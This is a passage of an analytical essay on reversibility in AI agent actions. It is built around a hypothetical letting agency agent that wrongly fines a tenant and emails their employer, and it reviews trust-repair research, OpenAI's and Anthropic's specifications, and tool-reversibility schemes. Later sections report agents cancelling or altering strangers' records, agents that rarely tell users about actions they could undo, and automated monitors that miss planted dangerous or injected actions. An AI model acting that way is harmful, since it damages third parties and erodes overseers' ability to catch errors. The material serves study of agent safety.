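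Sunstein also observes that irreversible harm can fall on both sides. A company under a wrongful injunction might go out of business before the trial. If the letting agency's AI agent held back the fee and the email for a few days and the tenant really was in arrears, the agency would get its $40 slightly late, or at worst lose it. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for the email than for the fee, although only the fee takes something from the tenant.

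### Winning back trust

The tenant will also have to decide whether to trust the letting agency again. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) ran an experiment on how trust recovers, with 262 participants, nearly all college-age students. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return.

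The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had fixed its choices so that it returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received handwritten notes falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, participants received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, an apology, both, or neither. At the end, everyone rated how trustworthy the partner had been.

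| Average trust at the end (out of 7) | No message | Apology | Promise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner returned nothing twice | 3.48 | 3.99 | 4.77 | 4.85 |
| Partner returned nothing twice after lying | 2.21 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.64 |

Participants who had lost money but had not been lied to trusted the partner again after a few rounds of fair treatment. A promise made this much faster, raising the share of people who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. By the sixth round the advantage had shrunk to 7 points because everyone had seen the partner behave well, and that remaining difference could have been chance. The apology made no reliable difference to whether people passed their money.

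The researchers estimated that, in the long run and without any later message, people who had heard the lies would be 37 percentage points less likely to pass their money. They concluded that trust never fully recovers from deception. "Never" is a strong word, because the experiment had only five fair rounds and the long-run figure is a projection from a statistical model. But the gap in the final ratings is large, and neither a promise nor an apology came close to closing it.

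The letting agency made an honest mistake, so this is fairly good news for it. The agency would be in a worse position if the agent had told the manager that staff had checked the ledger when nobody had. The tenant might then treat the whole episode as a lie, and a correct ledger in May would do less to reassure them.

Two features of the experiment probably made recovery easier than it usually is. Participants learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money, so the partner could win back someone who had stopped dealing with them. A customer who changes banks never sees how well the old bank behaves afterwards. The tenant has a lease and will see how the landlord behaves, much as Schweitzer and colleagues say an employee with an untrustworthy boss would. The partners were also anonymous strangers, and the researchers expected a breach in an established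 relationship to do more harm.

The experiment also doesn't prove that apologies are useless, because its apology was only a short admission of fault, with no explanation, offer to repay or request for forgiveness. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fairly people felt treated and how they responded, especially after a bad outcome. Excuses worked better than justifications. "Our software credited your rent to someone else" is an excuse, because it concedes that the result was wrong and gives a cause. "We have to report arrears promptly" is a justification, and the tenant would probably like it less.

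### When to apologise and when to deny

The right response also depends on what the other person thinks went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students watched a video of a job interview and acted as the hiring manager. The recruiter told the applicant, an accountant, that her old employer said she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she didn't know the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. A separate group of 71 students rated her just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her response.

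| Willingness to hire her (out of 7) | Before the accusation | After it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She did it on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

Apologising worked slightly better after an accusation of incompetence, and denial worked much better after an accusation of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues argue that most people accept that a competent person sometimes makes a mistake, so admitting one does little harm. People tend to think that only a dishonest person acts dishonestly, so a single admission convinces them that the person is dishonest. Even the better response to each accusation left her rated lower than at the start, so neither answer fully repaired the damage from an unproven accusation.

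Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Repairing trust with individuals* reports it too, though groups judged more harshly than individuals unless the response suited the accusation. Fuoli and colleagues, in *Denial outperforms apology*, say that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found it. *Denials and apologies* extends the reasoning to whether a victim is willing to reconcile. A denial makes the accused seem less responsible, which protects their apparent integrity.

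These findings suggest that the letting agency should apologise for a bookkeeping error, and that it would be tempted to deny everything if the tenant accused it of inventing arrears to collect fees. They are less informative about the tenant's position, because the experiments measure confidence in the person accused of wrongdoing and don't include the client with the wrong tax return. The agency is the wrongdoer in the tenant's case, so a response that restored its reputation could leave the tenant $45 short and still under suspicion at work.

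A second experiment, with 444 students, is more relevant to the tenant, whom the manager also sees as accused. Before rating the applicant, the students read that a state board had investigated and found her either guilty or innocent. Students who had heard that she did it on purpose, and then learned that she was innocent, rated their willingness to hire her at 5.67 on average if she had denied it and 4.38 if she had apologised. A tenant who is embarrassed by the manager's questions on 2 April, and says sorry to end the conversation, may therefore recover less when the correction arrives. That correction would also come from the letting agency, which has less authority than a board that has audited the files.

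When the board found her guilty of acting on purpose, the students rated her integrity about the same whether she had lied (2.72) or confessed (2.63). They were less willing to hire her if she had lied (2.82) than if she had confessed (4.07), but Kim and colleagues still worried that this penalty was too small to discourage false denials. Restored trust is therefore poor evidence that a sender has put anything right.

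### Forgiveness

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that nobody can undo what they have done, because other people respond to it and the consequences pass out of the actor's control. She thought forgiveness was the remedy, because without it people would remain tied forever to the consequences of a single act. She also held that forgiveness has to come from someone else.

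If Arendt is right, the sender cannot carry out this remedy alone. The letting agency can refund a fee without the tenant's agreement, much as a database update can be reversed without anyone's consent, but it can only ask for forgiveness. The tenant may refuse or not answer, and owes the agency neither an explanation nor a quick decision. A sender who treats an action as reversible because the other person will probably understand is relying on forgiveness it hasn't yet asked for.

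Forgiveness also repairs less than Arendt's word "remedy" might suggest. It releases the person who acted, and it may bring some relief to the person who forgives. But a tenant who completely forgives the letting agency still owes the bank $30 and has the same more expensive car loan. Forgiveness can remedy what happened between the agency and the tenant, but it doesn't reach the manager and the lender who acted on the agency's mistake, because they and the tenant have nothing to forgive each other for.

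### Can a repaired relationship be stronger than before?

Some people come out of a dispute trusting the other side more than before. Marketing researchers call one version of this the service recovery paradox, in which customers whose problem a company fixes well end up more satisfied than customers who never had a problem. If this were common, a mistake followed by a good repair might leave the affected person better off.

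A 2007 meta-analysis by de Matos, Henrique and Rossi found the service recovery paradox in customers' satisfaction, but found no reliable effect on whether they meant to buy again, what they told other people or how they saw the company. *Customer Participation in Service Recovery*, another meta-analysis, found that involving customers in a repair works better when they help decide its outcome and when the company adds compensation. In the tenant's case, the letting agency would ask what the mistake had cost and what the letter to the manager should say, instead of sending $40 and a standard apology.

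Schweitzer and colleagues' game doesn't show whether people who were cheated got back to where they would have been, because it had no group whose partner was fair from the beginning. The reported earnings imply that slightly under half of the participants who heard no lies and got no message passed their money in the first two rounds, and the researchers projected that about nine in ten would do so in the long run. But the first figure includes the second round, after the partner had already cheated them once. People whose partner was always fair might have reached nine in ten sooner, and with more money.

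The tenant should be compared with that missing group too. After a prompt refund, a frank explanation and a good letter, the tenant may trust the letting agency more than in March, having seen how its staff deal with a mistake. It is fair to count that as a benefit. But the agency can work on its relationship with the tenant every month, while the tenant has no such chance with a lender that has already refused the loan. And a manager who has read one accusation and one correction has learned that the tenant was not in arrears, which the manager would have assumed if nobody had written.

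## How do model specifications count reversibility now?

The letting agency's AI agent could not easily have detected that the March rent was in the wrong account, but it could have predicted that an email to an employer would be hard to take back. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both direct the model to give weight to reversibility. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, but they use these documents in training, so the wording may affect whether an agent considers someone like the tenant before acting.

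### OpenAI's 2025 rule

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 covers reversibility mainly in a section called "Control and communicate side effects". OpenAI asks the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action in proportion to its goal. Its examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files, editing external documents and even generating text, which uses the user's time and money. A user may well have asked for the ticket, so OpenAI seems to use "side effect" for almost anything the model does that has an effect outside the conversation.

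OpenAI also gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. This correctly classifies the email to the tenant's employer, although a backup can restore a deleted file and can't undo the effect of an email that a manager has read.

OpenAI is fairly clear that the model should favour approaches it can easily reverse itself over those that would need extra work from the user. Its specification has no category for anything that only an outsider can reverse, such as the entry in the tenant's credit file.

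OpenAI is less clear about whose position has to be restored. It says in one sentence that the model should disrupt "the user, as well as non-users" as little as possible and that its approach should be easily reversible where possible. It doesn't specify for whom an action has to be reversible.

| What OpenAI asked for in 2025 | Who would do the reversing | Whose position counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer approaches that are easy to reverse | The model, or failing that the user | Unspecified |
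| Disrupt people as little as possible | Nobody, since the aim is to avoid the effect | The user and non-users |
| Avoid "bad surprises" | Nobody, for the same reason | Mainly the user, whose intentions decide what is a surprise |
| Back up data before an irreversible step | The model or the user | Whoever needs the data, usually the user |

The agent can refund the $40 late fee on its own in seconds, so by OpenAI's test the fee looks like the safest of the three actions. But the fee also cost the tenant $45 in bank and phone charges that the refund didn't cover. An agent that took "reversible" to mean reversible for the tenant would at least check how much money was in the tenant's account before charging the fee.

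OpenAI defines bad surprises as unexpected, lasting, negative outcomes that the user might not have intended. The false email to the employer qualifies, because the letting agency never meant to spread a falsehood. But if the tenant really had been a month behind and the agency had wanted the employer to know, the email would have done what the agency intended. It would not be a bad surprise, even though the agency could not follow it with a correction.

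The requirement of proportion probably protects the tenant more. An agent collecting one month's rent has little need to write to an employer, and a model following OpenAI's wording should have asked the tenant for the money first. OpenAI also suggests that before an irreversible step the model should try a dry run, document what it does and outline how to reverse or mitigate it. With a list of everyone who received the false claim, the tenant would know where to send a correction. However, OpenAI wants the model's work to be legible so that authorised parties can monitor it, and nothing suggests that the tenant would be one of them.

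### Whom the examples protect

The section gives two examples. In the first, a user asks the model to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional messages. The model should offer to show the user the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the messages instead of deleting them. In the second, a user who wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit has given the model their social security number. When the model finds a website that asks for the number as part of a web address, it should look for an official source instead.

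The second example, a disclosure, is a good one because nobody can make an unknown website delete a number. But in both examples, the person who might lose something is the user, who is there to answer questions.

Other parts of the document follow the same pattern. OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a scope for any long task that covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Its examples of acceptable side effects are time or money spent, and data or access required. It suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for permitted tools, time limit, maximum cost, constraints on tools and further details. A careful letting agency could use the constraints to stop its AI agent from emailing anyone except tenants, but the form has no field for who else the work might affect.

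When the user's goals are unclear, the model should minimise the "irreversible costs" that a misunderstanding could cause. If the user may have made a mistake, it should ask them to confirm before doing anything potentially costly. These are sensible precautions against misunderstandings between the model and the user, but in the tenant's case the agent understood its job and the ledger was wrong. The agent should have asked the tenant, because an employee asked to confirm the arrears would probably have looked at the same ledger and said yes.

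OpenAI did consider people outside the conversation. Its overview of risks includes "execution errors", where the model understands the task but carries it out badly, and one example is sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person. That is very close to what happened to the tenant. OpenAI's remedies include controlling side effects, which the same passage of the April version (OpenAI, 2025) did not mention. The model should also consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction. An agent told only to "chase the arrears" might therefore infer that a tenant wouldn't want their employer to know. This doesn't help if the letting agency explicitly orders the email, because that leaves little to interpret.

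### From root level to user level

In October 2025 the rule on side effects, like the ban on whistleblowing, had the highest authority in the document, called root level. Even OpenAI's own messages to the model in a particular product couldn't override it. Mowshowitz quotes the change from OpenAI's changelog for the version of 29 October 2026: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." OpenAI had also updated the document in August, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention side effects.

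A user-level rule is a default that a user or developer can override only with an explicit instruction. Guidelines rank lower, and the model can set them aside because of hints in the context. So an agent should limit its side effects unless a user or developer explicitly tells it otherwise.

Mowshowitz called the change a demotion and was sad about it, but also reported a more relaxed view from "Opus", presumably Claude Opus, that the change has no practical effect given what users could already do.

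There is a good argument for this. The 2025 rule applied within the scope the user and the model had agreed, and the user decided which side effects were acceptable. If the letting agency told its agent to email employers, those emails were in scope. The rule only required the agent to limit them, for example by writing to one manager instead of the whole personnel department and leaving out details the manager didn't need. A letting agency that wanted to embarrass its tenants could do so under either version.

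But the new level also lets someone waive the requirement to limit side effects. Suppose the agent's instructions include "clear the list quickly and don't worry about side effects". In 2025, the second half conflicted with a root-level rule, so the model should have ignored it. In the new version it looks like an explicit override, and the model should follow it unless another rule forbids that. Real instructions will often be vaguer. "Don't ask me for confirmation" clearly lets the agent act without checking with the user, but it is hard to tell whether it also lets the agent ignore how much it disrupts other people.

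The waiver might instead come from the company that sold the letting agency its arrears software. That company would be the developer in OpenAI's terms, and the developer's instructions outrank the user's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of the developer's instructions, so the letting agency could have to apologise for emails that its agent sent under an instruction nobody there had read.

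The changelog line gives no reason for the change, but OpenAI's general policy suggests one. OpenAI had already written in 2025 that it puts as many instructions as possible at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic, and makes root-level rules only where it thinks they are necessary. This reasoning is convincing for the inbox example. A user who wants to delete six months of promotional email without checking will bear the loss, and a model that insisted on archiving would be a nuisance. OpenAI had also warned that asking for confirmation too often teaches people to approve everything automatically.

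This reasoning doesn't apply to the tenant, who bears the loss but has no say in the instructions. OpenAI gives no authority to instructions that reach the model through its tools, unless someone with authority delegates it. So if the tenant replies to the agent's first reminder with "I've paid, please don't contact my employer", the agent doesn't have to follow the request. OpenAI has a good reason for this, since otherwise anyone who could email an agent could control it. The agent can presumably still treat the reply as information, and "I've paid" is a strong reason to check the ledger. But only the user and the developer can waive the rule on side effects, and the tenant can't reinstate it.

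I would not exaggerate how much this one change matters.

 Few people may ever write such a waiver, and a business can cause most of the same harm simply by asking for it.

### What else changed in 2026

Root-level rules still offer some protection. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on using them to stop a model from exposing private personal information or breaking the law. He thinks this shift is a mistake because it plays down physical harm, but it might help the tenant. If OpenAI counts rent arrears as private personal information, the email to the employer could be forbidden whatever the model's instructions.

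Another sentence still at root level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that wrongly decided the tenant was fictional might email a real manager. Mowshowitz asks why OpenAI mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action must count as real too. The omission probably matters little if OpenAI still uses "side effects" as broadly as it did in 2025.

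The new version also has wording that could cover third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The tenant is one of those people. This value should matter most when the instructions leave the model some choice, as was true of the 2025 passage on third parties' preferences.

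The examples in the new version are still mostly about the user. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade press article, describes two. In one, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the payee's bank details have changed. In the other, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. OpenAI calls the idea behind the second example "contextual integrity": information that is fine in a private answer may be out of place in an email or a shared document.

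The same idea would help the tenant if it covers information about people other than the user. The tenant gave the letting agency the manager's name as a reference, and the agent used it to pass on a claim about arrears. OpenAI tells the model not to use context "merely because it is available", which describes the agent's mistake. KIberblick also reports that the model must not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. The rule concerns the model's own memory, but an agent reporting on a recalled email should be just as careful.

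In a third example, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI notes that a user might regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise this and help the user reflect, but should leave the decision to them. This pause comes at the right moment, before an irreversible step. But the reason given is the user's possible regret, so the recipient benefits only if the user is the kind of person who would be sorry.

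Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new version for including many examples with obvious answers, which don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example is easy because the right answer also serves the user's interests. A harder example would be a user who wants to send a true and damaging message about somebody else.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) relies more on the model's judgment and less on fixed rules. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people, whose interests Claude should give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. The tenant is one of the other people.

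Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider the severity of a possible harm, including how reversible the harm is. OpenAI's 2025 rule depended instead on whether the model or the user could reverse the action. A refund reverses a late fee but not a bounced phone bill payment, so Anthropic's criterion is closer to the question the tenant would ask.

The accompanying example is much less helpful to the tenant, because it is a catastrophe for the world or for Anthropic. That fits the company's view of the stakes, since the same document says humanity needs to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes" in developing AI. A model could reasonably apply the factor to smaller harms, but it has no example of how much weight to give one person's standing at work.

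Reversibility is one factor among several, and the others mostly favour the tenant:

- Breadth counts against them, because a harm that affects many people matters more and this one affects a single person.
- Consent counts in their favour. Claude can be more relaxed about a risk that someone has accepted for themselves, and the tenant accepted nothing.
- Claude should be more reluctant to be the proximate cause of a harm than to contribute to one that somebody else commits. The agent sent the email itself.
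- Claude should hold uninstructed acts to a higher standard than instructed ones, so the email is harder to justify if writing to the employer was the agent's own idea.

The letting agency can't simply instruct Claude to ignore the tenant's interests. Claude should generally put avoiding inappropriately harmful actions ahead of being helpful to the businesses and people it works for, and following that instruction would be a form of help. In this respect, Anthropic's constitution protects the tenant better than a user-level rule would. The drawback, which Askell and Carlsmith concede, is that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. They also see real downsides to excessive caution, and a letting agency that is owed rent has interests too, so the model can't avoid the problem by never sending anything.

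Anthropic also says that stopping a long task to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. Claude should take special care with potentially destructive actions, and asking for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. "Reversible" here most naturally means that the supervisor can change the choice later, as with a draft or a file. An email to an employer destroys nothing, so an agent that read only this passage might send it without stopping. It might well hold the email back if it first asked how reversible the harm to the tenant would be.

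## Can AI agents and their safeguards tell which actions cannot be undone?

OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to favour reversible actions, but a model can do this only if it knows which actions are reversible. Its tools provide little of that information. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing what a tool does. Developers can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems, but MCP has no field for how to reverse the tool's effect, who can do so or how long reversal remains possible. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to supply this information.

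### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five reversibility classes and suggest what an agent may do in each.

| Class | What it means | What the agent may do | Example at the letting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing | Act | Read the tenant's ledger |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user | Edit a private note after saving the old version |
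| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Charge a refundable $40 late fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Lock the tenant out of the online rent account |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Email the tenant's employer |

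The report to the credit agency would also be R4, because its purpose is to give information to an outsider. A call that has several effects takes the class of the least recoverable one, and an unknown tool counts as R4. Except for disclosures, an organisation can lower a class if it records a reason, for example that it saves a copy of a private file before the agent edits it.

R1 covers only calls that meet Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state is fully recorded, it can be written back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The misplaced March rent would fail the last condition if the other tenant had already paid less because of the surplus, even though any employee can move the money back.

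R2 protects the affected person much less. The sender's side decides what remaining difference from the original state is acceptable. The letting agency could approve a monthly budget for late fees, and its AI agent would then charge the tenant $40 without asking anyone. The tenant's phone bill payment would still bounce. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund doesn't by itself show that all the consequences are limited, and that an action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives. They want developers to consider severity separately.

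### Scores, and a disagreement about email

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1 instead of using classes. An expert in the field first writes down how each tool's effect could be reversed. If a tool has an exact inverse, its score is the expert's confidence in that entry, say 0.95. If the effect can only be compensated for, the score is reduced by a loss for what the compensation leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. A loss of 0.1 would give 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. An external side effect scores zero.

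Before the agent acts, the system looks for a series of steps that would undo the proposed calls. The series gets the score of its weakest step, and the system refuses the calls if that score is below 0.80. If the letting agency's agent proposed an edited note (0.95), a late fee (0.855) and an email to the employer (presumably 0), the series would score 0 and the system would refuse all three calls. But it would let the agent charge the fee alone, because 0.855 is above the threshold. The loss of 0.1 depends only on the type of compensation, so it would be the same for a tenant with $60 in the bank as for one with $4,000.

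Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service tasks for airlines, retail and telecom. The safeguard raised scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two strongest models did worse on both airline and retail tasks, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail. A safeguard that refuses whatever it can't reverse will also refuse some of what customers need. These scores measure completed tasks, so they are poor evidence of how much harm the refusals prevented.

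The third scheme, in *Revisable by Design*, sorts actions into idempotent (the action changes nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible. It counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi would put the email in R4 and could put a refundable payment in R2.

The schemes disagree because they address different questions. *Revisable by Design* is about whether a user who changes their mind halfway through a task can still get what they now want. If the user moves a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, a second email to the guests is enough. For the tenant, whose manager has read about the supposed arrears, a second email only partly repairs the harm. An agent's developer could adopt either scheme and truthfully say that the agent takes reversibility into account, but only one of them would make it stop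 before emailing the employer.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. They put 115 of the other 203 in R4, so if the labels are right, more than half of the tools that change something can do something that nobody can undo.

Waghmare and Sufi also compared their labels with the ones developers had supplied through MCP, where they could find them. MCP's labels have no equivalent of R2. When converted into classes, the developers' labels differed from theirs for 118 of 481 tools. The developers' labels would have let the agent act without asking on 20 tools where Waghmare and Sufi wanted it to ask, and made it ask on 41 where they did not.

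The draft classes are also unreliable. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with an AI's help and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had put in R1, but Sufi put only two tools in that class and 65 in R4.

This isn't independent evidence that the draft was wrong half the time, because the reviewer was a coauthor and approved most of the AI's suggested ratings in batches. The AI also made mistakes. For example, it suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it missed that the tool could save its results to a file. Still, the ratings moved mostly in one direction, and Waghmare and Sufi give reasons to expect that. The review sometimes used different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could reverse it and whether possible failures should count.

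### When a change sends a message by itself

The assumption about outsiders exposes a problem with the definition. If an agent deliberately delivers something to an outsider, the call is classed as R4, even if the agent can delete the message. But if the agent changes something and the software notifies people as a by-product, the class depends only on whether the agent can reverse the change.

Suppose the letting agency's AI agent marks the tenant's account "in arrears", and the software automatically emails the guarantor, the tenant's father. The agent can change the status back in a second, so the call could be R1, and the agent could make it without asking. If the agent had sent the father the same email directly, that call would have been R4, even though he learns the same thing either way.

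This is hard to reconcile with the third condition for R1, that no outsider has seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi kept the rule in the version they tested and say the boundary between an intended disclosure and an incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

The rule is practical because calendars, shared documents and customer databases notify people about all sorts of changes, and if every possible notification made a call R4, an agent could do very little office work without asking. But the rule ignores who receives the notification and what it tells them. Telling a colleague that a meeting has moved is very different from telling a father that his child is behind with the rent.

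### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents from two existing benchmarks to see where their safeguard would have stopped to ask. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of them, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent would read.

Once the agent has read data, the safeguard also rates as R4 any call that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action. Their safeguard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 runs. A simple rule that asks before every change would have done so in 18.

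The safeguard caught the 11 extra attacks because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure. A web address can carry information to whoever runs the site, such as the social security number in OpenAI's example, so "read-only" tools can still disclose information. Because of how the sample was chosen, the result doesn't show how well the safeguard would work in general.

The classes didn't reduce interruptions either. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the safeguard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run each. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay can't show whether people would have answered correctly.

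Another set of tests checked whether undoing works when somebody else has since used the result. An agent edited a file, another person edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the saved copy, which erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A program that merged the versions kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In Git, a program that tracks changes to software, the documented way to undo the agent's change removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. Undoing an action can therefore itself affect other people.

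### What agents do when an action is permanent

Agents don't always stop when a tool's effect is described as permanent. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. According to its description, the cancellation tool's action was permanent and nobody could undo it. The researchers varied the search tool's results. When the search returns two matching reservations, an agent that cancels one without asking may cancel a stranger's flight.

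They ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 agents, with 80 runs per agent for each version of the search. They ran some versions on three of the newest models available in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol).

| What the search returned | Earlier agents: share of runs in which they acted | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
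| One of two matches, with a note that there might be more | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, and the total | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted in more than half of the runs in which the search reported two matches. The newest models never did, but they went ahead almost every time when they had no sign that a second record existed.

These rates depend on the agents' instructions, which told them only their role. When Zhao and colleagues added a line telling the agent to ask if more than one record matched, the earlier agents' rate with a total fell from 54% to 9%. The line also made them less willing to act even when only one record matched.

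In another version of the test, Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that they could undo the action at any time and gave them a tool for doing so. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. That would have been reasonable if they had also told the user about the second record in time for the user to object. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search gave a total of two, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

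This is a single test on older models, but it illustrates a danger in permitting actions because they are reversible. An undo tool is useful only if someone learns there is something to undo, and that took the letting agency eleven days.

A wrong action can also affect someone outside the conversation. In a benchmark where agents serve simulated shoppers, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one seeking help. When the lookup tool returned the second customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and revealed some of their data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

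Nothing in the tool's output had shown the agents that a second customer existed, so more caution about irreversible actions would not necessarily have helped. A better lookup tool, which asked for a street address and returned an account only if the address matched, made it impossible for the agents to reach the wrong account. They then completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. This check works when the customer knows the address and tells the truth. The letting agency's bookkeeping software could presumably have used a similar check before it credited the March rent to the wrong tenant.

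### Checks in products

Developers have started to build such checks into products. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working when nobody is talking to them and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it uses read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). It asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Users can also set their own rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts (OpenAI, 2026, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*). One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

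The approval step works only if people read what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a rate of 97.1% in a week of data from Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Users also started 13.4% of Kiro sessions with approvals switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rates don't by themselves mean that people are careless.

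A better test is to plant a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't easily explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

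Anthropic has therefore made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users. A second model reviews the agent's proposed actions and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the same planted commands. Other tests gave very different results, including a test of an earlier version that Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes.

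| What the check had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks on software systems | 81% |

The 17% may be the best guide to ordinary mistakes because it comes from real cases, though there were only 52. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses the company examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

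The 81% comes from tasks chosen to be hard, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so it is not an estimate of everyday performance. Many of the misses happened because the check didn't examine edits to files inside the user's project, since the user can review those later. Some of those edits made risky changes to the systems involved. A programmer can restore an edited file in seconds, but that doesn't reverse what another system did after reading the edited version, much as deleting a credit entry doesn't reverse a lender's refusal.

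The check would also have been little help to the tenant, even if the letting agency's AI agent had used it. Anthropic designed it to judge whether the user has authorised an action, and the letting agency had arguably authorised this one. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return, so it would not have received the tenant's reply if they had answered a reminder with "I've paid". Anthropic left out tool results mainly to stop attackers from manipulating the check, but this also excludes objections from anyone other than the user.

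Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that benchmarks encourage agents to continue when unsure. Some graders, for instance, give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. They want an agent to pause when it lacks a required detail, cannot confirm a fact that the next step depends on, or has no clear approval for a serious commitment. The agent should then say what is missing and either ask, run one check or hand over to a person. In 144 test scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and still allowed 75% to 92% of authorised tasks.

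The tenant needed the second kind of pause, but it would not have happened automatically. The agent had found no March rent in the ledger and had no obvious reason to think anything was unconfirmed. It would have paused only if the tool for reporting arrears had required a second source, such as a reply from the tenant.

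## How should a specification count reversibility from the affected person's side?

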